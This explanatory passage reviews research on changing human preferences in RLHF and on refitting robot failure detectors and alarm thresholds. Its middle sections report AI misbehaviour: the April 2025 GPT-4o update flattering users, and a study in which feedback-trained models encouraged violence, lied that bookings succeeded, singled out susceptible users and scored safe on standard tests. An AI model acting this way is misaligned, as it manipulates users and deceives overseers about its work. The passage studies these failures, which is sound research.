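If people really have changed their minds, developers can let old comparisons fade gradually. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with NS-DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's training penalty by

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is the time step when the person made the comparison, T is the current step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The same weights work for training a reward model. At γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest step has a weight of 1, and one from 20 steps earlier has a weight of 0.36.

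The table applies these weights to the earlier example, in which there are 100 comparisons at each of 100 steps and preferences change after step 80.

| γ | New comparisons' share of the weight | Weighted share favouring A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain pooling) | 20% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 0.99 | 29% | 56% | +0.23 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 38% | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 88% | 26% | −1.04 |

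With a lower γ, the weighted share follows the change more closely but makes less use of the data. At γ = 0.95, it is about as precise as a share from 3,900 equally weighted comparisons, and at γ = 0.90 that number falls to 1,900.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Meta's language model Llama-2-7b-chat. In one experiment, they labelled 10,000 pairs of answers with one reward model up to a certain time step and a different one afterwards, then measured how often the trained policy ranked new pairs as the later reward model did. When the change was recent and affected most pairs, NS-DPO was as much as 20% more accurate than ordinary DPO. The two methods did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and NS-DPO also matched DPO when preferences did not change.

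Another experiment simulated gradual change by shifting survey answers from those of people in the United States towards those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the date to the prompt hardly helped.

These tests show that discounting works when the simulated change suits it. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues switched the labels from helpfulness to safety and calculated γ from the date of the switch. Developers usually won't know that date, or whether the preferences changed in a single switch. Such a switch also resembles new instructions more than people changing their minds.

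Their theory suggests that learning preferences that change takes much more data than learning fixed ones. For a simplified kind of policy, their bound on the lost reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The usual bounds for fixed preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as many.

No weighting can help until feedback on the new preferences arrives. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves this for a case with two actions, where the right action switches once, at an unknown moment. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the switch is equally likely at any point. A policy that gets no feedback does best by changing actions halfway, which leads to about 250 mistakes on average. A policy that gets feedback and changes actions after its first mistake makes only one.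 The proof assumes that the feedback reveals the right action, but a thumbs-down on a long answer often doesn't reveal it.

### Forgetting preferences that still hold

NS-DPO discounts comparisons by their age, whether or not the preferences behind them have changed. If developers collected all their comparisons about refusing dangerous requests in the first 20 of 100 steps, each would have a weight below 0.02 by step 100 at γ = 0.95. The comparisons would then have almost no effect on training, though people may still feel just as strongly about these refusals.

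A reward model can forget in the same way if developers retrain it from scratch on recent data. It can also do so if they continue training it from its previous weights, because the new training changes those weights.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another. They tested policies, so their results apply only indirectly to separate reward models. They measured accuracy as the share of comparisons on which training had moved the policy towards the preferred answer, relative to the original model. An unchanged policy would score 50%.

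| Dataset and order of training | First objective, before second stage | First objective, after second stage | Second objective, after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2: coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
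| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |

Training on helpfulness partly undid the harmlessness training on HH-RLHF but not on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safety comparisons had a much stronger initial effect. Developers therefore can't assume that an update will either preserve or erode refusals. The test compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so it doesn't measure how often the updated policy would refuse.

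One way to protect old preferences is to restrict the direction of each update. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a reward model for generated images to pictures from newer image generators. At each training step, it calculates the gradient on the new comparisons, g_new, and the gradient on a batch of old ones, g_ref. It uses the two to check for conflict and projects the new gradient:

g_proj = g_new − [(g_new · g_ref) / ‖g_ref‖²] · g_ref

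This removes the part of the new gradient that lies along the old one. If g_new is (3, −2) and g_ref is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The update still changes the first weight to fit the new data, but it leaves the second weight unchanged because the two gradients conflict there.

Bhandari and colleagues' results cast doubt on how much projection would help language models. In their experiments, the gradients for the old and new objectives were already nearly at right angles, so projection would have changed the updates very little, yet some forgetting still occurred. Projection can also protect preferences that ought to change. When people have switched from preferring A to preferring B, the old and new comparisons push the gap between the two scores in opposite directions, so projection tends to block the correction.

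Ideally, an update would make a model forget only what has changed, and *PEARL* (2026) tests such selective forgetting on simulated users. In one test, 75% of the users changed their preferences over the first three passes of training, called epochs, and then settled. Every method's average reward fell sharply during the change. By the tenth epoch, PEARL led a greedy method, which favours whatever currently looks best, by 3.6 points. PEARL had explored more while preferences were changing, so it had more information to use once they settled. For an assistant, exploring would mean showing some users answers they may dislike.

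### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it added a reward signal based on a new source of preferences, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update also changed how OpenAI used memory and newer data.

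The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 3.0 on the main signal and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 2.5 and 1.0. If user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the totals are 3.0 and 2.7, so training favours the frank answer. Raising the weight to 0.8 changes the totals to 3.0 and 3.3, so training favours the flattering answer.

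OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company doesn't report results from training the model without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

The warning signs before release were weak.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
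| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success partly by thumbs ratings, and a model trained to earn more approval tends to get better ratings. OpenAI had to choose between the test's positive results and the experts' unease. It released the model and later concluded that this was the wrong decision.

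The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities. In the later post, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle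 updates along with their known limitations.

The thumbs ratings probably differed from the main signal because they measured something different. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at the time, and a user can like an answer that is bad for them. Neither post suggests that users had changed their minds about what they wanted from ChatGPT.

### Training directly on users' approval

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user approval is the main training signal. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already had safety training, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and other language models rated the conversations on the users' behalf. The researchers then trained the model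 on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which uses the ratings directly and needs no separate reward model.

The researchers wrote four kinds of scenario in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

| Scenario | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish | Encourage violence, drug use or theft |
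| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Hiding the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The policy learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four scenarios. Training also increased such behaviour in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

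Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when only 2% of all users were susceptible, the policy learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with everyone else. It learned to target these users even when the descriptions did not imply that they were gullible.

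Average results can easily miss such behaviour. If a policy behaves harmfully in 90% of its conversations with 2% of users, only 1.8% of all conversations are harmful. A random sample of 50 conversations then has about a 40% chance of containing no harmful ones. The trained policies often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% case the differences disappeared.

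Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety comparisons into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the scores on standard tests, so the policy looked safer than it was. Second, before training, they had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the policy stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter did not remove this subtler behaviour, which still received good ratings.

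The study used only simulated users, in scenarios the researchers chose because they expected trouble. It shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users' ratings would reward it. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led language models to mislead real human judges about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update later provided a case from a widely used product, but OpenAI's posts describe a general shift towards flattery and give no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

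Paid judges are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on judges in general.

### Past, present or future preferences

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would discourage flattery that users come to regret, but not flattery that they come to want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time and the AI system's actions can affect that change.

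In the main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. His original self rates each showing at −100, and his changed self rates it at +100. The table gives the totals for three showings, counting inaction as 0.

| Preferences that judge each showing | Total for three showings | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |
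| Bob's preferences at the time | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Show the theories |
| Bob's final preferences | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Show the theories |

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to using final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Bob's initial preferences seem the safest choice, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep him believing, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob will keep saying he wants more of the same.

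Following a person's initial preferences can also lead to a change they regret. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to change people's later preferences, but it can still do harm. For example, clickbait increases engagement today but makes readers distrust later recommendations, and the system doesn't take that distrust into account. A system that looked further ahead would take it into account, but it could also gain from kinds of influence that take longer to work.

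Carroll and colleagues also consider judging the system by the preferences people would have developed without it. This standard allows for natural changes of mind, but it gives the system no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have on their own. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so an assistant judged this way would still turn him into an unhappy poet.

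Developers could instead decide which version of a person should count, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one to choose. Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's story with a personal trainer who nudges a tired client to exercise. The tired client doesn't want the nudges, but the energetic person he becomes is glad of them. The problem has the same structure, but many people would approve of the influence in this version.

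Discounting old comparisons also involves deciding which preferences count. Son and colleagues acknowledge that NS-DPO treats people's present preferences as the ones that matter. Once developers release the policy, its future users have to use a model trained on past preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. A clearer explanation of a hospital letter might pass this test, since patients would probably welcome it both before and after using the assistant. But in the examples of Bob and Derek, inaction is the only policy that passes.

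## Does refitting a failure detector on new rollouts restore its warnings?

Refitting usually improves a detector's ranking of runs after a change, but the gain takes time to appear and can still leave many runs in the wrong order. Old data cause less trouble here than they do for a reward model, because old runs generally keep their correct labels. People may change their minds about which explanation of a hospital letter is better, but generally not about whether a green block is on the yellow block. The result depends more on how quickly new labelled runs arrive and how much of its earlier learning the detector keeps.

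### Learning from the moments when people step in

One source of labels is the person who takes over when a robot is about to go wrong. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius around these interventions. A person, rather than a learned failure detector, watches the robot arm throughout and takes control when necessary. The recorded interventions determine how much each step counts in training the next policy.

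Sirius sorts the recorded steps into four groups and gives each group a target share of the training. A step's weight is its group's target share divided by the group's actual share of the data. The shares of the data in this example are invented.

| Recorded steps | Share of the data | Target share | Weight of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
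| The 15 robot steps before each intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| All other robot steps | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The steps just before an intervention get no weight because the robot was probably already making a mistake. Liu and colleagues chose 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react.

Over three rounds of deployment and retraining, the policy succeeded more often on its own and the person intervened less. The researchers also tested which runs to keep when only 500 could be stored. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping all the data, while discarding the oldest or the newest runs did worse.

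*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) presents Sirius-RM, which uses the same interventions to train a detector so that nobody has to watch the robot all the time. Sirius-RM labels the steps before each intervention as failures and trains a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary robot steps and from the interventions.

During a run, another network predicts 200 possible versions of the next ten steps. The detector signals a person to watch if the predicted states are far from anything in the human demonstrations, or if the classifier rates several recent states as likely failures. The person then decides whether to take over. After each round, developers retrain the policy and the detector on all the data collected so far.

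The table shows how often the robot and the person together completed the task. It starts at round 2 because a person had to watch every run in round 1 to supply the first labels. ThriftyDAgger is an earlier system that asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree or when a learned estimate of risk is high.

| Task | Sirius-RM, round 2 | Sirius-RM, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 2 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
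|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2% | 98.7% | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| Packing a coffee pod (real) | 83.5% | 92.5% | 50.9% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

These results don't show whether the detector improved, because a better policy also raises the joint success rate. Suppose the robot completes 60% of its runs alone, the detector catches three quarters of the other 40%, and a person rescues every run it catches. The joint success rate is then 90%. If a better policy completes 85% alone and the detector catches only half of the other 15%, the joint rate rises to 92.5%, even though the detector has become worse.

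Liu and colleagues also tested the Sirius-RM detector separately. A person watched every run and intervened freely, and the researchers compared the steps the detector flagged with the steps the person treated as failures. They calculated a score by dividing the number of steps both marked by the number at least one marked. For example, if the person marks steps 100 to 139 and the detector flags steps 120 to 159, they share 20 of 60 steps, so the score is 0.33. Sirius-RM scored between 0.21 and 0.32 on the four tasks, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for ThriftyDAgger.

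A low overlap isn't always bad, since a useful alarm may start before a person would react. But Liu and colleagues don't report how the overlap changed from round to round, so it's unclear whether retraining kept the detector accurate as the policy improved.

### Retraining detectors for many tasks

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, which extends the approach to robots that perform many tasks. Its world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, is trained on recordings of many tasks and then stays fixed. Each task has its own small failure classifier, which takes the world model's internal features as input.

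After each round, developers fine-tune the classifier on the latest interventions only, so that it reflects what people currently regard as risky. A separate check for unfamiliar states uses data from every round. It flags a state whose distance from familiar ones exceeds a chosen percentile of the distances in a validation set, and the percentile follows the formula

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 × exp(−3.2p)

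The check is supposed to become less sensitive as the robot needs less help. Liu and colleagues define p as the share of human intervention, but with that definition the percentile falls as interventions become rarer, which makes the check more sensitive. The formula fits their description if p is instead the share of steps the robot performs on its own. If that share rises from 50% to 90%, the percentile then rises from about 92 to 94.

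Over three rounds, the Sirius-Fleet policy's success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and by 45% on real arms. With monitoring and help, it was above 95% in both settings. The detectors also triggered requests for help less often, partly because a rule makes them less sensitive as interventions fall.

Agreement with a person who watched throughout was 99.4% for setting a mug on a coffee machine but only 45.0% for turning off a tap. On all five tasks compared, using both the classifier and the check for unfamiliar states gave better agreement than either alone. As with Sirius-RM, the researchers don't break these results down by round.

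Intervention rates, like joint success rates, can improve even if the detector hasn't, because a better policy needs fewer interventions. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a similar system whose intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, but ARMADA also started from a higher rate. To isolate the effect of refitting, researchers have to compare different detectors on the same runs.

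### Refitting the last layer after every run

Jadhav and colleagues make this comparison with Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF). SFF learns from whether each run succeeded, so it needs no interventions. It updates after every run instead of between rounds.

SFF computes 130 numbers at each moment c when the policy chooses its next actions. Of these, 128 come from two hidden layers that stay fixed after deployment. The other two are a constant 1 and the fraction of the time limit that has passed. The risk score is θ·z_c, where z_c is the list of these 130 numbers and θ is the list of weights in the last layer.

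After run e, SFF chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_k (ρ^(e−k) / n_k) Σ_c (y_k − θ·z_c)² + a‖θ − θ_start‖² + δ‖θ‖²

The outer sum covers all runs since deployment, and the inner sum covers the n_k moments within run k. The outcome y_k is 1 if run k failed and 0 if it succeeded, and θ_start is the last layer's original weights.

| Part of the formula | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (y_k − θ·z_c)² | Moves scores towards 1 in failed runs and 0 in successful ones | The outcome is the only label |
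| 1/n_k | Gives every run the same total weight | Failing runs last longer and would otherwise dominate |
| ρ^(e−k) | Reduces the weight of older runs | Old conditions may no longer apply |
| a‖θ − θ_start‖² | Pulls the weights towards their original values | A few outcomes shouldn't overturn what the detector learned before deployment |
| δ‖θ‖² | Pulls all the weights slightly towards zero | This keeps the calculation stable |

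An invented detector with a single weight shows how the pull towards the original values works. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2, its input is always 1, and every new run fails. Fitting the outcomes alone would set the weight to 1 after the first run. With the pull, and ignoring ρ and δ, the weight after N runs is

(N + 0.2a) / (N + a)

With a = 10, the weight reaches 0.60 after ten runs and 0.84 after forty. With a = 100, it reaches only 0.27 after ten runs and 0.43 after forty. A larger value of a therefore protects the detector from a few misleading outcomes but slows its response to a real change.

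SFF can solve for the best weights exactly, without repeated small training steps. It keeps running totals in a 130-by-130 table and a list of 130 numbers rather than storing runs, and it solves one set of equations after each run. On one core of a small robot computer, the update takes about 4 milliseconds, compared with up to 13.8 seconds for retraining the whole detector on all past runs.

Jadhav and colleagues chose to refit only the last layer after an earlier version, which updated the whole network in small steps during each run, never ranked runs clearly better than a frozen detector. The hidden layers' weights moved by less than 3% in that version. This is evidence against only one way of training those layers, and another might do better.

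### Real robots after a change of task or policy

The real-robot test uses 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on SO-101 robot arms. Each sequence begins with 15 runs of one task, ten to train the detector and five to set its threshold. After the remaining runs of that task, the sequence switches to another task or, in two sequences, to another version of the policy. The detectors receive no signal that marks the switch.

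Each task has its own fine-tuned copy of the VLA, so changing the task also changes the network that supplies the detector's input. The frozen detector was not trained on features from this new network.

Jadhav and colleagues compared SFF with two ways of refitting the whole detector. A full reset discards the old detector when the task changes and trains a new one on runs of the new task. Periodic retraining refits the detector every 20 runs on all past runs. The table gives AUROCs computed on pairs of runs of the same task, so a detector can't score well just by recognising which tasks are hard.

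| VLA | Frozen, before the switch | Frozen, after | Full reset, after | Periodic retraining, after | SFF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.656 |

SFF ranked runs better than the frozen detector for all four VLAs, with an average gain of 0.121 (95% interval 0.077 to 0.162), but it did not always restore the earlier ranking quality. For π0.5, it recovered only about a third of the drop. For π0, there had been no drop, and SFF improved a detector that had been weak from the start. The before-and-after comparison is rough because it uses different sets of runs.

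Even after the update, the detector ranks runs only modestly well. On average, a successful run still scores higher than a failing run of the same task in about a third of pairs.

For three of the VLAs, the researchers recorded their planned comparisons with the frozen detector in a private, time-stamped repository before they opened the results. For SmolVLA, they recorded the plan about two hours after opening the result, and the SmolVLA figure in the table comes from a later run that gave SFF the same inputs as the other detectors. They chose to compare SFF with the full reset and periodic retraining only after seeing the main results. On average, SFF led the reset by 0.044 and retraining by 0.031, and both intervals exclude zero, but these results need confirmation on new data.

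The gain also depends on how strongly SFF pulls the weights towards their original values. The real-robot results above use a = 10, which the researchers had fixed beforehand using one set of simulated tasks. On three of the six simulated sets, a = 100 had worked best. With a = 100, the average gain over the frozen detector fell from 0.121 to 0.043, and there was no gain for π0.5.

All of these results come from replaying recordings. The original features weren't saved, so the researchers ran the recorded camera images through each policy again and used a task only if the policy's new actions closely matched the recorded ones. SFF also used the length of each task's longest recorded run as its time limit, which a live robot wouldn't know in advance. This probably made little difference, since removing the time input hardly changed the ranking.

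### Smaller gains in simulation

In simulation, the researchers could change one condition at a time while keeping the policy fixed. They ran SmolVLA on robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO set and dimmed the light, recoloured objects, moved the camera, or imitated wear by weakening the fingers' grip or the arm's movements. They used 200 ordinary runs to train each detector and set its threshold, then changed the conditions every 60 runs.

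The researchers designed SFF on one set of tasks, fixed its settings, and tested it once on each of five others. The AUROCs below cover runs 21 to 60 after each change. The novelty detector measures how far the VLA's features are from those of earlier successful runs. It doesn't learn from failures or update its scores.

| Test set | Frozen | SFF | SFF minus frozen (95% interval) | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
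| LIBERO-10 (main test) | 0.707 | 0.736 | +0.030 (−0.0004 to +0.063) | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | +0.050 (+0.017 to +0.081) | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | +0.021 (+0.005 to +0.037) | 0.796 |
| Spatial, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 | +0.033 (+0.011 to +0.056) | 0.756 |
| Spatial, retrained policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | −0.008 (−0.028 to +0.010) | 0.629 |

SFF beat the frozen detector on four of the five test sets, by 0.02 to 0.05. On the main test, it met the standard the researchers had set in advance, a one-sided p-value below 0.05, but the 95% interval just includes zero. Three of the five sets use the Spatial tasks on which the researchers designed SFF, and all five use SmolVLA, so the results cover less variety than one would expect from five test sets.

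The gains in simulation are probably smaller than on the real arms because the frozen detector degraded less there. Its score stayed between 0.66 and 0.78 in simulation, where the policy's network didn't change during a sequence, but fell close to 0.5 on the real arms, where the network did change.

Refitting wasn't always best. The novelty detector clearly beat SFF on LIBERO-Goal without any failure labels, but it did much worse on LIBERO-10. A simpler method skipped the hidden layers and applied similar updates to weights on the raw inputs. In a later check with one random seed, it ranked runs better than SFF on three of the five sets, so the fixed hidden layers may contribute less than the regular updates.

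Better ranking led to some earlier warnings. On LIBERO-10, SFF raised an alarm on 48% of failing runs before the time of the task's quickest success, compared with 39% for the frozen detector. SFF's overall false-alarm rate stayed near the target except when the lighting and the objects changed together. The researchers didn't mark when each failure became unavoidable, so even these early alarms may have come too late to save the runs.

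### The cost of updating

SFF gives no benefit just after a change, when an operator may need warnings most. In the first ten real runs after the change, SFF and the frozen detector both had an average AUROC of 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, SFF reached 0.71, while the frozen detector was at 0.51. A team that replaces its policy every ten runs would gain almost nothing from this kind of update.

The small number of failures explains the delay. If a policy fails in 40% of runs, the first ten runs after a change contain only about four failures, which is very little evidence for setting 130 weights. Some of those failures may also share an irrelevant feature, such as a shadow across the table, and the update can wrongly give that feature weight as a sign of failure.

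Updating can also make a detector less accurate when nothing has changed. On the real arms before the switch, SFF's average AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen detector. Jadhav and colleagues' own version of SAFE, trained on the same ten runs and not updated, reached 0.68. In simulation, before the first change, SFF ranked runs slightly worse than the frozen detector on four of the five test sets, by up to 0.038, and equally well on the fifth.

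The researchers attribute this loss to noise from having few outcomes. If updating lowers AUROC by 0.06 before the first change and raises it by 0.12 afterwards, as in their real-robot averages, it improves the overall average only when more than roughly a third of a robot's runs come after that change. A robot that will do one task in one place with one policy may be better off with a frozen detector.

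SFF also needs someone or something to judge every run, and wrong or missing outcomes can weaken its ranking.

### Why starting again did badly

In simulation, a detector that was reset ranked runs worse than one left unchanged, even though a reset seems sensible after a large change, when the old runs describe conditions that no longer exist. The table shows AUROCs on the tasks used to design SFF and on the same tasks with new random seeds.

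| Update | Design set | New seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen detector) | 0.705 | 0.719 |
| Last layer refitted after every run (SFF) | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Full reset at the true moment of change | 0.691 | 0.684 |
| Full reset when a test detects a change | 0.654 | 0.671 |
| Whole detector retrained on the last 50 runs | 0.664 | 0.663 |
| Whole detector retrained on all runs so far | 0.660 | 0.672 |

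Late detection of the change explains part of the problem. On the design set, the test detected the change a median of 17 runs late, more than a quarter of the way through the 60-run block. But even a reset at the exact moment of the change did worse than the frozen detector.

A more general explanation is that the detector has too little data after a reset. Many signs of failure, such as an arm hovering over an object without grasping it, probably stay the same when the light changes. A detector that discards its old runs has to learn these signs again from a handful of new failures. Resetting only SFF's last layer to its original weights at each change also worsened its ranking, by 0.020 to 0.094 on the five test sets and by 0.030 on the real arms.

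Another check supports the same conclusion. Jadhav and colleagues fitted the last layer using only runs from the same condition as the run to be scored, including later runs that a deployed detector couldn't have seen. Each fit used about 30 outcomes. On four of the five test sets, this layer ranked runs less accurately than the frozen detector did, so using data from the right condition didn't make up for having so little of it.

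Lost data can't fully explain the poor results, though, because retraining the whole detector on all past runs did about as badly as retraining it on the last 50. Retraining all the layers on a few hundred runs may itself make the ranking less reliable, whereas SFF keeps hidden layers that already work.

The real-robot results fit this account. In those tests, a full reset raised the average AUROC from 0.536 to 0.613. The old detector was only slightly better than chance after the switch, so discarding it lost little. SFF still did better than the reset, which suggests that something useful carried over between tasks and policy versions.

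SFF discounts old runs very slowly. In the simulations and on the real arms it used ρ = 0.999, which halves a run's weight after about 690 further runs. Removing the discount changed the simulated AUROCs by at most 0.004, so the improvement came from adding new outcomes to the old ones. Pooling old and new comparisons likewise gave the best reward models in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

Both results come from tests where the standard of success stayed the same. If a warehouse began to count a dented box as a failure, some old runs would have the wrong label. With 500 old runs and ρ = 0.999, it would take about 330 new runs to outweigh the old ones in total, or about 70 at ρ = 0.99. Developers who know that the standard has changed would do better to relabel or remove the affected runs.

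### Refitting from a batch of labelled runs

Developers can also wait until they have collected a batch of labelled runs from the new setting. Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this in *FARM*, with a detector of the same name. The detector reads the internal state of VLA-JEPA, a robot model that includes a world model, without changing VLA-JEPA. The state consists of 768 lists of 1,024 numbers each. A small network reduces each list to 32 numbers, combines the shortened lists using learned weights and produces a failure score.

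To adapt FARM to a new robot or policy, Pei and colleagues continue training its small network on labelled runs from the new setting. This changes 33,985 weights, compared with 130 for SFF. FARM also lacks SFF's anchor, which pulls the weights back towards their original values during training, so developers depend more on having enough labelled runs and on stopping the training in time.

FARM may have an advantage over SFF when developers replace the policy. SFF uses features from the policy's own network, so a new policy can change what those features mean. FARM's features come from a world model that stays fixed, so they should keep more of their meaning, although they also depend on the policy's actions.

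FARM's within-task AUROC averaged 0.853 on held-out simulated runs of seven tasks it had trained on. This shows that the world model's features contain useful signs of failure. This score isn't comparable with SFF's results after a change, because FARM was tested on familiar tasks and conditions.

The two studies also test adaptation differently. Jadhav and colleagues score each run before SFF learns from it or any later run, so their test includes the poor warnings just after a change. Pei and colleagues use cross-validation, scoring each run in the new setting with a network trained on other runs from that setting. Their test can show how well FARM works once a batch of labels is available, but not how many runs a robot must complete before the warnings improve.

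## What does moving the alarm threshold change, and what does it guarantee?

Moving the threshold can't improve a detector's ranking, but developers who set it with the right rule can limit either false alarms or missed failures.

### Why an old threshold loses its guarantee

A conformal threshold's guarantee holds only while new successful runs resemble the old ones, and they may not after someone dims the lights or replaces the policy. If half of the new successful runs then score above all the old ones, those runs will trigger false alarms.

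*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which presents a failure detector for two-armed robots, attributes such shifts to changes in the surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware and sensors. It recommends adaptive thresholds or refitting for robots used for long periods.

A safety margin can preserve the guarantee if developers know how large the shift could be. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses this approach in robot planning. It measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, developers can use the 95th percentile of the old peak scores instead of the 90th if this distance is at most 0.05. If it could exceed 0.10, no percentile of the old scores is high enough. A new policy could easily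 cause a shift that large, and developers rarely know the shift's size beforehand.

### What a fresh calibration set costs

Developers can instead collect new successful runs. If the policy succeeds 60% of the time, it takes about 15 runs to get the nine successes needed for a 10% false-alarm rate, and about 32 runs to get the 19 needed for a 5% rate. Someone has to judge whether each run succeeded, and the alarm is unreliable in the meantime.

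The minimum number of runs also gives only a rough threshold, because the guaranteed 10% is an average over all the calibration sets developers might have collected. With nine successes, about one set in seven produces a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 20%. With 99 successes, the true rate is between 7% and 13% for about two sets in three. To reduce the role of chance, the two-armed robot study randomly splits its successful runs in half 32 times and averages the resulting thresholds.

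Developers have to set the threshold again after every change, which they can do only if they notice the change. *ARMADA*, which retrains its policy in rounds, uses 30 runs per round to set the threshold.

### A threshold that moves after every success

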